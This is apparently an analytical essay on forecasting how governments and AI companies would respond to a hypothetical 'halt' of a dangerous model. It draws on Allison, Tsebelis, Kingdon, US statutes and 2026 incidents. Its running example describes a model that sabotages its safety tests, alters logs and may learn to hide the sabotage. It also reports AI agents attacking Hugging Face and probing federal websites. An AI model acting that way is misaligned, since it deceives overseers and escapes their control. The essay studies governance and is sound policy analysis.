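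Bendor and Hammond argue that Allison, who convinced many readers that rational actor explanations are weak, tested a feeble version of the model, with no uncertainty, no future beyond the immediate choice and no proper treatment of the opponent's response. In their example, the United States can inspect Cuba closely or casually, and the Soviets can install missiles or hold back. The Soviets want to install only if inspection is casual, and the Americans want to inspect closely only if the Soviets are installing. One side would want to switch from any fixed pair of choices, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. With the payoffs Bendor and Hammond give the United States, the Soviets install the missiles 60 per cent of the time. A federal inspector and a company tempted to keep a few copies of its model running could end up in the same position. A scenario writer who assumes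 perfectly rational actors therefore cannot always derive a single course of events.

They are equally critical of the idea that simple routines make behaviour predictable. Chess has only six kinds of piece, each with simple moves, but far too many possible games for anyone to play through. When an organisation has many rules, outsiders may not know which one officials will apply, just as they may not know which precedent a judge will choose. Routines also make action possible, since the Navy could not have improvised a blockade without them.

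Some of Allison's evidence is weaker than it first appears. He blamed a ten-day delay in photographing western Cuba largely on a turf fight between the CIA and the Air Force. Krasner attributes only five of those days to the fight, and the rest to engine failure and bad weather. Allison and Philip Zelikow published a revised edition of the book in 1999, but Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that it leaves some of the original conceptual problems unresolved.

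Allison's account of how governments carry out decisions has held up best. Krasner finds him much more convincing on this than on how Kennedy chose. Although Kennedy gave the blockade nearly all his time, the Navy was forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before he knew there had been any contact with Soviet vessels. Krasner also accepts that agencies may make policy themselves when the President isn't paying attention, and that in a short crisis he may have to accept the options they offer as they are. Bendor and Hammond still value writing down rival explanations and comparing them, but they would use far fewer variables than Allison did, perhaps only formal authority, expertise and outside political support.

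### The halt example read three ways

The first case is an American government that acts as a single decision-maker and wants to keep control of AI and stay ahead of China. If the company stops, its American rival takes the lead, and the country's lead over China shrinks from about six months to three. The company could lose its whole position, so its board's view is a poor guide to the national interest. If officials think losing control would be 100 times as bad as losing those three months, stopping is worthwhile when continuing adds more than one percentage point to the chance of losing control. An official who takes the sabotage seriously would probably put the risk higher. The President orders the company to stop everything except testing, and starts worrying about what the rival's model will do in three months.

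The organisational reading depends on the procedures agencies already have. Suppose the Defense Department knows how to drop a supplier, the Commerce Department how to test models and control exports, and the Justice Department how to investigate a leak. None of them has ever stopped research inside a private company while keeping the model available for tests. Defense suspends its own use of the model, Commerce sends testers, and Justice looks for whoever gave the newspaper the memo. Meanwhile the research continues. The President may ask for the testing-only option and be told by the experts that they can guarantee only a complete shutdown, much as happened with the surgical air strike. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic looked rather like this, since the department relied heavily on its purchasing powers.

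To model the decision as internal bargaining, a writer has to decide who is in the meeting and what each person's interests are. The national security adviser has promised the President that the lead over China is safe. The Defense Secretary's staff use the model every day, the Commerce Secretary has praised the company in public, and the Attorney General doesn't want to lose in court. The company's chief executive joins by phone, but nobody has invited its head of safety. They agree to the company's plan, with federal inspectors added and a review after 30 days. None of them wanted this outcome at the start, but they can all accept it. The outcome might have been different if the head of safety had attended.

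The critics' findings suggest that this president's own goals should count for more than his officials' bargaining, because he would be paying close attention. But he has only a week, so he will probably choose from the options as the agencies describe them, and their procedures will determine much of what then happens at the company. A sensible forecast would use the agencies' routines to predict which options he is given and how his order is carried out, and his goals to predict which option he chooses. Bargaining matters most if he is undecided or distracted.

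### Is the world in equilibrium?

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that writers check at each step whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already taken all the actions that best serve its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. This check works with any of these readings.

This test catches incentives that a writer has overlooked. Someone proposing an international AI safety agreement may forget that the signatories, who would otherwise be racing, will probably look for ways to break out of it. The test also flags the five companies in *AI 2027* that hand over their computing power without suing.

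Writing the events out in order also exposes inconsistencies. While drafting a later scenario, the AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman AI coder. The team then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. They went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop it, and they also changed their current policy priorities.

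A story can pass the test and still be unlikely, because a situation may have more than one equilibrium. Bendor and Hammond use the game of chicken, in which a side that stands firm while the other gives way gets 8 and the other gets −3. If neither gives way, both get −10. It is an equilibrium for either side to back down while the other stands firm, so a scenario in which Washington yields and one in which Beijing yields would both pass. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the related danger that writers may become too confident in a story because they have imagined it in such detail.

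One reader objected in the comments that the test "goes out the window" with leaders like President Trump, citing his tariffs and incoherent export controls. The reader imagined China's leader, Xi Jinping, insulting Trump on national television over AI, which might shift American policy dramatically while hardly changing either country's incentives. The AI Futures Project replied that it doesn't believe the world is in equilibrium and uses the question as a sanity check. It counts against a plan if the plan works only when a major actor goes against its incentives. But a plan can reasonably rely on a president behaving irrationally if the writer argues that he probably will do so in the required way.

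The reply is sound, though the disagreement arises partly because it is unclear who the actor is. A president who retaliates after an insult may be acting against the national interest but in his own, because he wants to look strong to his voters. Applying the test to the president rather than the country would account for that motive. But it would also make the test easier to cheat, because a writer can invent a private motive for almost anything. To prevent this, the writer should state the leader's goals before the decision arises and keep to them afterwards.

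Another commenter objected that scenario writers make unstated assumptions about who is allowed to decide and who can override whom. An official may have a strong incentive to halt the model but no authority to do it. The equilibrium test covers this only if the writer has listed the legal constraints.

### When the leader's personality matters

Krasner thought the biggest puzzle of the missile crisis was why Kennedy risked nuclear war over missiles he knew did not dramatically change the strategic balance. Krasner looked for the answer in Kennedy's values, and wrote that "a different man could have chosen differently". Robert Kennedy later said that if six of the fourteen people involved had been President, the world might have blown up. That is one participant's impression, but it suggests that people with the same information and similar official goals would have acted very differently.

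A leader's personality is worth modelling when the leader can act largely alone, is paying attention and gets divided advice. It matters less when the law or the available options leave little choice, or when nearly any plausible officeholder would do the same thing. The halt example meets all the conditions for modelling personality. If the crisis comes after January 2029, the writer also doesn't know who the President will be.

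Inventing one vivid president and following him through the story hides this uncertainty. It is better to pick the few traits that could change the decision, such as patience and attitude to risk, and run the decision with different values of each. Bendor and Hammond point out that two actors with identical goals will value the same option differently if one cares less about the distant future. For the halt example, a writer might also vary how the President reacts to public embarrassment and whether he trusts technology executives.

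Suppose a cautious president would order the halt 80 per cent of the time and a competitive one 20 per cent of the time, and each is equally likely to be in office. The overall chance of a halt is 50 per cent, but that is far from the figure for either president, so the scenario needs a branch for each. If the figures were 52 and 48, the writer could leave out the president's personality and work on other parts of the scenario.

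The writer should then keep the same president throughout each branch. If the story needs two such halts, treating them as independent events, each with a 50 per cent chance, gives a 25 per cent chance of both. If the same president makes both decisions, the chance is 34 per cent (half of 0.8² plus half of 0.2²).

### Choosing how much to open up

Bendor and Hammond argue that Allison's bargaining model includes so much that it explains very little. A scenario that modelled every agency, faction and adviser would have the same problem, and would be too long for most readers. A workable rule is to model an institution's parts separately when they want different things and the scenario's outcome depends on which of them prevails.

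A scenario needs to model internal bargaining only when officials want different things and their disagreement could change what the government does. If the Commerce and Justice Departments disagree about the wording of an order that will go out anyway, the writer can treat them as one actor. The same applies when officials all want the same thing, however important the decision. If they share a goal but disagree about the facts, the scenario needs a careful account of what evidence arrives and when, more than it needs separate actors.

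The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* clearly meets both conditions, so its two anonymous swing voters needed names, jobs and motives. In the halt example, the people in the White House meeting need the same detail, and so do those at the company, where the head of safety and the chief executive want opposite things. The writer can keep treating China as a single actor for the first week, unless someone in the meeting proposes a joint pause, in which case the writer has to ask who in Beijing would want one.

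## Legal authority, blocking points and time

A president who decides to halt work on a dangerous model needs legal authority for the order, and other people may be able to block or delay it. Scenario writers often leave this vague, although they could look up much of it, including which statutes exist, who has to agree, and how long similar steps have taken.

### Who has to agree

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the standard theory of veto players, the actors who must agree before a policy can change. For an ordinary American law, these are the House, the Senate and the President. Tsebelis (1995) argued that change gets harder as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart. It also gets harder when the members of each body agree closely with each other, because a proposer then has fewer internal divisions to exploit.

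For example, suppose AI policy runs on a scale from 0 (no restrictions) to 10 (a complete stop to advanced AI research), current policy is at 2, and everyone prefers whichever option is closer to their own ideal. A president whose ideal is 5 will accept anything from 2 to 8. A House whose ideal is 4 will accept 2 to 6, and a Senate whose ideal is 3 will accept 2 to 4. A new law has to fall between 2 and 4, the range all three accept. If the Senate's ideal were 1, it would accept only 0 to 2, and no stricter law could pass, however alarmed the president was.

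The House makes no difference in this example, because it accepts everything the Senate accepts. Counting veto players is therefore less useful than finding the one who is happiest with things as they are.

Unlike a law, an executive order needs only the president's approval, and it then becomes the status quo. Congress can overturn it with a new law, but the president can veto that law, so opponents need two-thirds of both chambers. The divisions that stop Congress from passing a law on AI therefore also make it hard for Congress to overturn an order, though a single judge can still suspend one.

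### Why change comes in bursts

Tsebelis's theory is better at predicting how far policy can move than when it will. John Kingdon addressed timing in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, arguing that public problems, worked-out proposals and political moods develop largely separately. A crisis or an election can briefly bring them together, opening what he called a policy window. Advocates with a proposal ready can then get it adopted, but the window closes once attention moves on.

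Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones took a compatible view in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), arguing that most policy stays stable for years because a small group of specialists runs it and national leaders can attend to only a few issues. When an issue does reach those leaders, new people get involved and policy may change a great deal at once. In later work on US budgets, Baumgartner and Jones found many more tiny and huge changes than a normal distribution would produce. The average pace of change is therefore a poor forecast for any particular year.

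American AI policy in 2026 looks like one of these bursts. The Trump administration had come to office promising to remove restrictions on AI. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June the President signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new models, and ten days later the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline. Officials reportedly finished the review framework in early August but kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

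Kingdon's account also suggests looking for a scenario's future laws among bills already drafted, because Congress will probably turn to one of them if a crisis opens a policy window in 2027. Two candidates are the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which members had introduced by late summer 2026.

### Matching a legal power to the order

A writer should first specify exactly what the government is ordering, since a power to stop a company from selling a model may not cover the company's own use of it. The writer should then find a statute that covers the order and check what the President must declare beforehand, whether the statute has expired, and how judges treated earlier uses. LawAI's 2024 memo, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, is a good starting point because it discusses US powers in order of likely usefulness. LawAI thought the Defense Production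 Act and export controls were particularly promising, but expected that a robust licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation.

A president who acts without a statute is in a weak legal position. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, relying on his general constitutional powers. A federal judge ruled against him after 21 days and the Supreme Court after 55. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an opinion lawyers still use as a guide that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, less certain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants.

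### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act grants several powers that differ greatly in strength. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes the power to put government orders first, which agencies use regularly, from the power to force companies to accept contracts and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities". Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. The President must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

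Congress designed the act to make companies produce things, so it is an awkward basis for ordering one to halt. The government's best argument would probably be that it can allocate the company's computing power to safety testing, leaving none for anything else. A judge might answer that Congress would have been clearer if it had meant to let presidents shut down research. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from ambiguous wording. Disobeying an order can be a crime, so the company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for emergency relief, which can come within days.

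Most of the act's powers were also due to lapse on 30 September 2026. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, but also two recent gaps, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and another in October and November 2025. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) shows that the act was still being used to fund projects in late October 2026, though that doesn't establish that the power to compel companies was in force. *AI 2027* uses the act in November 2027, so that part of the scenario depends on Congress having renewed it.

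A House bill would extend the act to 2031 but allow the priority powers only in declared emergencies and disasters. That limit would do little to delay a president, who can declare a national emergency with a signature.

### Emergency economic powers

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a largely foreign threat can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The act exempts "informational materials", such as books and films. Judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's ban on TikTok. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that an AI model and its outputs might be exempt too.

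In early 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of President Trump's tariffs, which he had based on this act. By then the tariffs had been in force for most of a year, so they had large effects despite the ruling.

The act hardly applies in the halt example, because the danger comes from an American company's own model. A Lawfare analysis of whether a president could require safety checks before a model's release quickly dismissed the act as a source of that authority.

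### Export controls

The closest real case to the halt example used export controls. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic had to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the government feared hackers could get around Fable 5's safeguards, while Anthropic considered the flaw minor. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It could not check its users' nationality, so it had switched both models off for everyone by midnight, according to the R Street Institute.

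Commerce could act this quickly because it used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. The department doesn't have to consult the public before sending one. It had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

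The legal basis was doubtful. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries but applied to all foreigners everywhere. It also isn't clear that letting someone prompt a model exports anything, because the user never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to such remote access, which implies that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

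No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued 11 days after the letter, as The Next Web (2026) reported, but dropped the case once access returned. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. It trained a new filter to block the reported technique, and Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order therefore worked for 18 days, despite its weak legal basis, because Anthropic obeyed it.

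The same letter would not stop the work in the halt example, because that model runs only inside the company, which knows its employees' nationalities. The company could lock out its foreign employees and carry on with its American staff and thousands of copies of the model. Rozenshtein points out that such an order could even remove some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### Consumer protection and the Federal Trade Commission

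The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. A practice is legally unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Congress wrote these rules long before AI agents escaping their instructions became a concern.

In October 2026 the FTC used them to investigate that sort of incident. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands, each more than 50 pages long, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes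 the inquiry as a consumer-protection matter. The agency could therefore investigate whether the companies' products had harmed or misled users without waiting for Congress to pass an AI safety law.

An agency with this kind of power can get information quickly but takes longer to change what a company does. The FTC confirmed an investigation of Facebook's privacy practices in March 2018 and announced a settlement 16 months later. In the halt example, the FTC could demand the altered test logs within days, especially if the company had advertised its safety testing. Ordering the research to stop would require a much longer process, and the FTC would struggle to show customer harm because the model had no customers.

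Officials can also get results just by asking. The June executive order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Yet on 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a wider release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. These events make scenarios in which companies obey informal requests more plausible, at least when a rival has just lost its best product overnight.

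### How long governments have taken

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order on Anthropic's models | Letter arrives, 12 June 2026 | Models switched off that night | Under 1 |
| CARES Act (US pandemic relief) | National emergency declared, 13 March 2020 | Signed 27 March 2020 | 14 |
| USA PATRIOT Act (surveillance and policing) | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Signed 26 October 2001 | 45 |
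| Dodd-Frank Act (US financial regulation) | Lehman Brothers fails, 15 September 2008 | Signed 21 July 2010 | 674 |
| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, 21 April 2021 | In force 1 August 2024 | 1,198 |

The starting point makes a big difference. The CARES Act took 66 days instead of 14 if the count begins at the first confirmed American case of Covid-19.

Congress passed the PATRIOT Act and the CARES Act quickly, each after a shock that almost everyone recognised, and both built on earlier proposals or programmes. The Justice Department had wanted some of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers for years, and the CARES Act sent much of its money through existing unemployment and small-business programmes. After the 2008 financial crisis, Dodd-Frank created new agencies and duties that a powerful industry opposed. During that crisis, Congress approved a $700 billion bank rescue 18 days after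 Lehman failed, so it could act quickly on emergency spending even though it took far longer to write new rules.

Signing a law may not change much immediately. Regulators approved the Volcker Rule, Dodd-Frank's restriction on banks trading for their own accounts, more than three years after the law passed. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that schedule, the last of these rules would apply more than seven years after the Commission first proposed the Act.

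The table includes only laws that passed, but most bills fail. In the Congress that sat from January 2023 to January 2025, members introduced more than 16,000 bills and joint resolutions, and 274 became law, or less than 2 per cent. That figure is somewhat too pessimistic as a base rate, since Congress often folds one bill into another. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* notes that Congress extended the act in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. A bill that the leaders of both parties want after a disaster also has much better odds than an average one. But a writer whose story needs a particular bill to pass should explain why it would be an exception.

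### Adding up the delays in the halt example

Suppose the company detects the sabotage 30 days after it begins, and the problem takes another 45 days to reach the President's agenda. Government lawyers need 30 days to find a legal power, inspectors and engineers need 60 to carry out the order, and a lawsuit adds 30. These illustrative figures total 195 days.

AI keeps improving during that time. FutureSearch reports a doubling time of about four months for METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. If the time horizon doubles every 120 days, it grows by a factor of 2^(195/120), or about 3.1, in the 195 days before the halt takes full effect. If a model could complete an eight-hour task when the sabotage began, its successor could complete one of about 25 hours. The government would then be stopping a different system from the one the safety team reported, though not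 necessarily one that is three times as dangerous.

The next table changes one delay at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Delay | Illustrative days | If short | Growth | If long | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the sabotage | 30 | 7 | 2.7× | 180 | 7.3× |
| Reaching the agenda | 45 | 3 | 2.4× | 180 | 6.7× |
| Finding authority | 30 | 1 | 2.6× | 399 | 26× |
| Carrying it out | 60 | 1 | 2.2× | 180 | 6.2× |
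| Litigation | 30 | 0 | 2.6× | 206 | 8.5× |

Some of these values come from real cases. The export order came three days after Fable 5's release, and Dodd-Frank was signed 399 days after the Obama administration's plan for financial regulation. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and the appeals court in Washington took 206 days to rule on Anthropic's designation. The long figures for detection and the agenda are guesses.

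Carrying out the order is the longest of the original delays, so shortening it saves the most time. An agency that had already practised shutting down a datacentre under inspection might save several weeks. The biggest risk is that a new law is needed, which could stretch the whole process to a year and a half. In a scenario, whether a usable statute exists therefore matters more than how fast officials work.

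The pace of AI progress matters about as much as anything the government does. Over the same 195 days, capability would grow about 9.5-fold if it doubled every 60 days because the model was speeding up research, but only about 1.8-fold if it doubled every 240 days.

A simple sum assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. But lawyers could look for a statute before the issue reached the President, and a lawsuit could proceed while engineers carried out the order. With both overlaps, the total falls to 135 days and growth to 2.2. If the newspaper story in the halt example brings the problem to the President in a week instead of 45 days, the original 195 days fall to 157.

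Litigation is the hardest delay to represent with one number, because a lawsuit delays an order only if a judge suspends it. Courts reached opposite decisions on suspension in Anthropic's two cases. The judge in California blocked one order on 26 March, 23 days after the Pentagon's formal determination (CGTN, 2026). The appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against military needs during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. A court that reasoned this way would probably leave a halt in place too. A 40 per cent chance of a 75-day suspension gives an average delay of 30 days, but the actual delay would be either 0 or 75 days. The scenario should have a branch for each, because capability grows 2.6-fold without the suspension and fourfold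 with it.

### Do scenario governments move too fast?

Critics of *AI 2027* doubted that the White House could set up its Oversight Committee and get a vote from it within a month. The slow laws in the table and the low share of bills that pass support their doubt.

People often argue that crises shorten delays, and the June export order is strong evidence for this. Tech Policy Press describes a frenzied process inside the administration that ended with a letter that a company obeyed the same evening. Such speed is realistic when one official can sign the order under an existing power and the company can comply by switching something off. Fear of something worse also makes companies obey faster. The same speed is unrealistic when the government needs Congress, or needs many people to do unfamiliar work at a company that is resisting.

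Haste can also weaken an order, because officials who decide in a week have less evidence to show a judge afterwards. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the official record behind the Pentagon's action against Anthropic "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

AI might also speed up the government's work, since it could read the company's logs, compare statutes and draft the order. If it made detection and legal research ten times as fast, they would take 6 days instead of 60, and the total would fall to 141 days. Capability would still more than double in that time, because the remaining delays come from waiting for politicians' attention, physical inspections and court dates. Using AI for the inspections too would save more time, but officials in the halt example might not trust it, since the best available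 model is the one that altered the logs.

The speed of the halt therefore depends on the route. If the President threatens the company and it gives in, a week is plausible. If he uses the Defense Production Act and the company sues, the order might take effect within days and a court might suspend it a few weeks later. If the story needs a new law, Congress can act within days, but it rarely does. President Bush signed the authorisation to use military force a week after the attacks of September 2001. That law was very short, and the far more detailed PATRIOT Act took 45 days.

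## How AI companies decide

Whether a company obeys a halt order or fights it in court depends on the people inside it, who may disagree as sharply as the head of safety and the chief executive do in the halt example. A scenario leaves out these disagreements if it treats the company as one person, usually the chief executive, or as a firm that simply maximises profit.

What a company would do to maximise profit depends on the period considered. A company that cares most about next quarter's revenue will release a risky model. If it cares more about its value in ten years, it may hold the model back for fear of a disaster, a lawsuit or a harsh new law. A writer can therefore present almost any decision as profit-maximising by choosing a period that suits the plot.

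### Coalitions and good-enough options

*A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March, describes a firm differently, as a coalition of managers, staff, investors and others who want different things and never settle on one goal. The firm has several separate targets, such as sales, costs and deadlines, and attends to them at different times. Two departments with incompatible aims can coexist for years if nobody has to satisfy both at once. Allison later drew on this account for his organisational model.

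Managers mostly follow standing procedures and look for new options only when the firm misses a target. They search close to the problem and to what the firm already does, and stop at the first option that meets every target. Suppose the company in the halt example wants a delay of no more than four weeks and a model that sabotages fewer than 1 per cent of its safety tests. Retraining takes three weeks and cuts the measured rate to 0.5 per cent. Stopping work to find the cause would take ten weeks. Managers choose retraining and never estimate what the longer investigation might have found, even though the model could have learned to hide its sabotage.

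Cyert and March tested part of the theory on a department store. They wrote one department's pricing rules as a computer program, which predicted about 95 per cent of nearly 200 ordinary prices to the cent. But a buyer sets prices every week, while an AI company may face a sabotaging model only once. The theory is likely to predict a company's first response to a crisis better than its last one.

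Cyert and March also argued that spare resources keep a coalition together, because managers can give each group some of what it wants. At AI companies, the scarcest resource is often computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and said the team had struggled to get enough computing power.

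For a company at a decision point, a writer needs to establish at least the following.

| Variable | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Power to stop | Who can halt a release, who can halt a training run, and who can overrule them |
| Cash and computing commitments | How long the company can pay its bills if its next model is late |
| Distance to rivals | How many weeks of delay would cost the company its lead |
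| Government contracts | What business the company would lose by refusing an official request |
| Liability | Who could sue over a release, a delay or a deal with rivals |
| Staff | How many people who are hard to replace would leave, and where they could go |
| Investors | What they can withhold, and when the company next needs it |

### OpenAI's board against its staff and investors

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company. Four of the six directors were enough to remove him, and nobody had the formal power to overrule them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

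Altman was back within five days. By Monday Microsoft had offered him and his colleagues jobs, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join him there unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. On 21 November the directors agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four who had removed him left the board.

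The staff won because nearly all of them acted together, OpenAI could not replace them, and a very rich company was ready to hire them all at once. The directors had also given them almost no explanation. A board might keep more of its staff if it could show them evidence of sabotage. *AI 2027* is credible here because OpenBrain's employees save their chief executive in much the same way. A scenario in which a board removes a reckless chief executive should show what the staff and the main investor do for at least the next week.

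### Safety frameworks as standing procedures

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required for each. These frameworks are the closest thing the companies have to a written procedure for stopping, so they are a good place to start a forecast, although the companies can rewrite them.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Models with "High" capabilities would need strong safeguards before release, and those with "Critical" capabilities would need them during development too. According to AINews, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, so the leaders make the decisions. The revision also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

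Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Time magazine that such one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Both companies had made their caution depend partly on what their rivals did.

The frameworks can slow development, though a reader could reasonably have doubted this before August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had critical hacking capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. By 18 August, OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) called this the first time the company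 had paused any development over safety. The trade publication Forkast reports that the pause covered OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts, and parts of other runs.

The framework was only one possible cause, because OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to that attack, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the attack and the Astra findings as signs of growing risk. Outsiders can't tell whether the written threshold or the public embarrassment over the attack would have been enough on its own.

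OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explains that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when it was written. The old rule had just delayed the company by two weeks, so a forecaster should check whether the new one still requires a pause.

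The second pause came in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to pause again. On 23 October it said training had restarted with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after an 11-day pause. If that is right, the pause began before OpenAI announced it and ended three weeks before the public was told.

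Neither pause set OpenAI back much. If AI capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 8 per cent in two weeks. The top American companies are about two months apart, so a complete two-week stop would cut a leader's advantage by roughly a quarter, and OpenAI stopped only part of its work.

Investors probably limit how much longer a company could hold out. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". That removed one source of pressure, but OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who would want to know when the next model was coming. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and its leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

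### Mythos and the options short of full release

An AI company can limit a new model to selected organisations, though scenario writers often give it only two options, to release the model or keep it secret. Anthropic limited access in this way in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic feared what attackers would do with the model, so it gave access to about a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their systems first. It also offered up to $100 million in free use.

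Anthropic said that its safety framework had not required the restricted release. Its leaders therefore went beyond their procedure, which a forecasting model based only on routines would not have predicted. The decision is weak evidence that the company put safety ahead of its interests. Anthropic gave up revenue, at least for a while, but it also won the gratitude of very large customers and showed how capable its AI model was. The choice satisfied the safety staff, the sales staff and probably the investors, and coalitions tend to settle on options like that.

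Before launching Astra, OpenAI later announced a similar plan. It would make the model widely available but at first limit its most advanced hacking capabilities to a group of testers. Two rivals with different leaders and rules had reached nearly the same compromise within months. A restricted release is now a sensible default forecast for a model whose main danger is misuse by customers. A restricted release wouldn't help in the halt example, because that model is dangerous inside the company and has no customers.

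### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both sides. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

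The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Their letter says Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

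OpenAI did not say which information was involved, so outsiders can't judge between the two accounts. Both could be partly true if a secrecy policy forbade something the researchers thought their safety work required. Such a conflict would be unsurprising under Cyert and March's theory, since one part of a company may invite an investigator in while another guards its secrets.

The dismissals are relevant to a forecast whichever account of them is right. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their departure had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. If it did, employees may take longer to raise the next warning with the company's leaders, or may take it to a newspaper first. Leaders may also disregard the warnings they receive. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's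 models began hacking outside systems.

More than 700 employees reversed a board decision in 2023, while three employees in 2026 could only publish a letter. Because staff power varies this much, a scenario should specify how many employees would act, how hard they would be to replace, and whether another company would hire them together.

### Can rivals slow down together?

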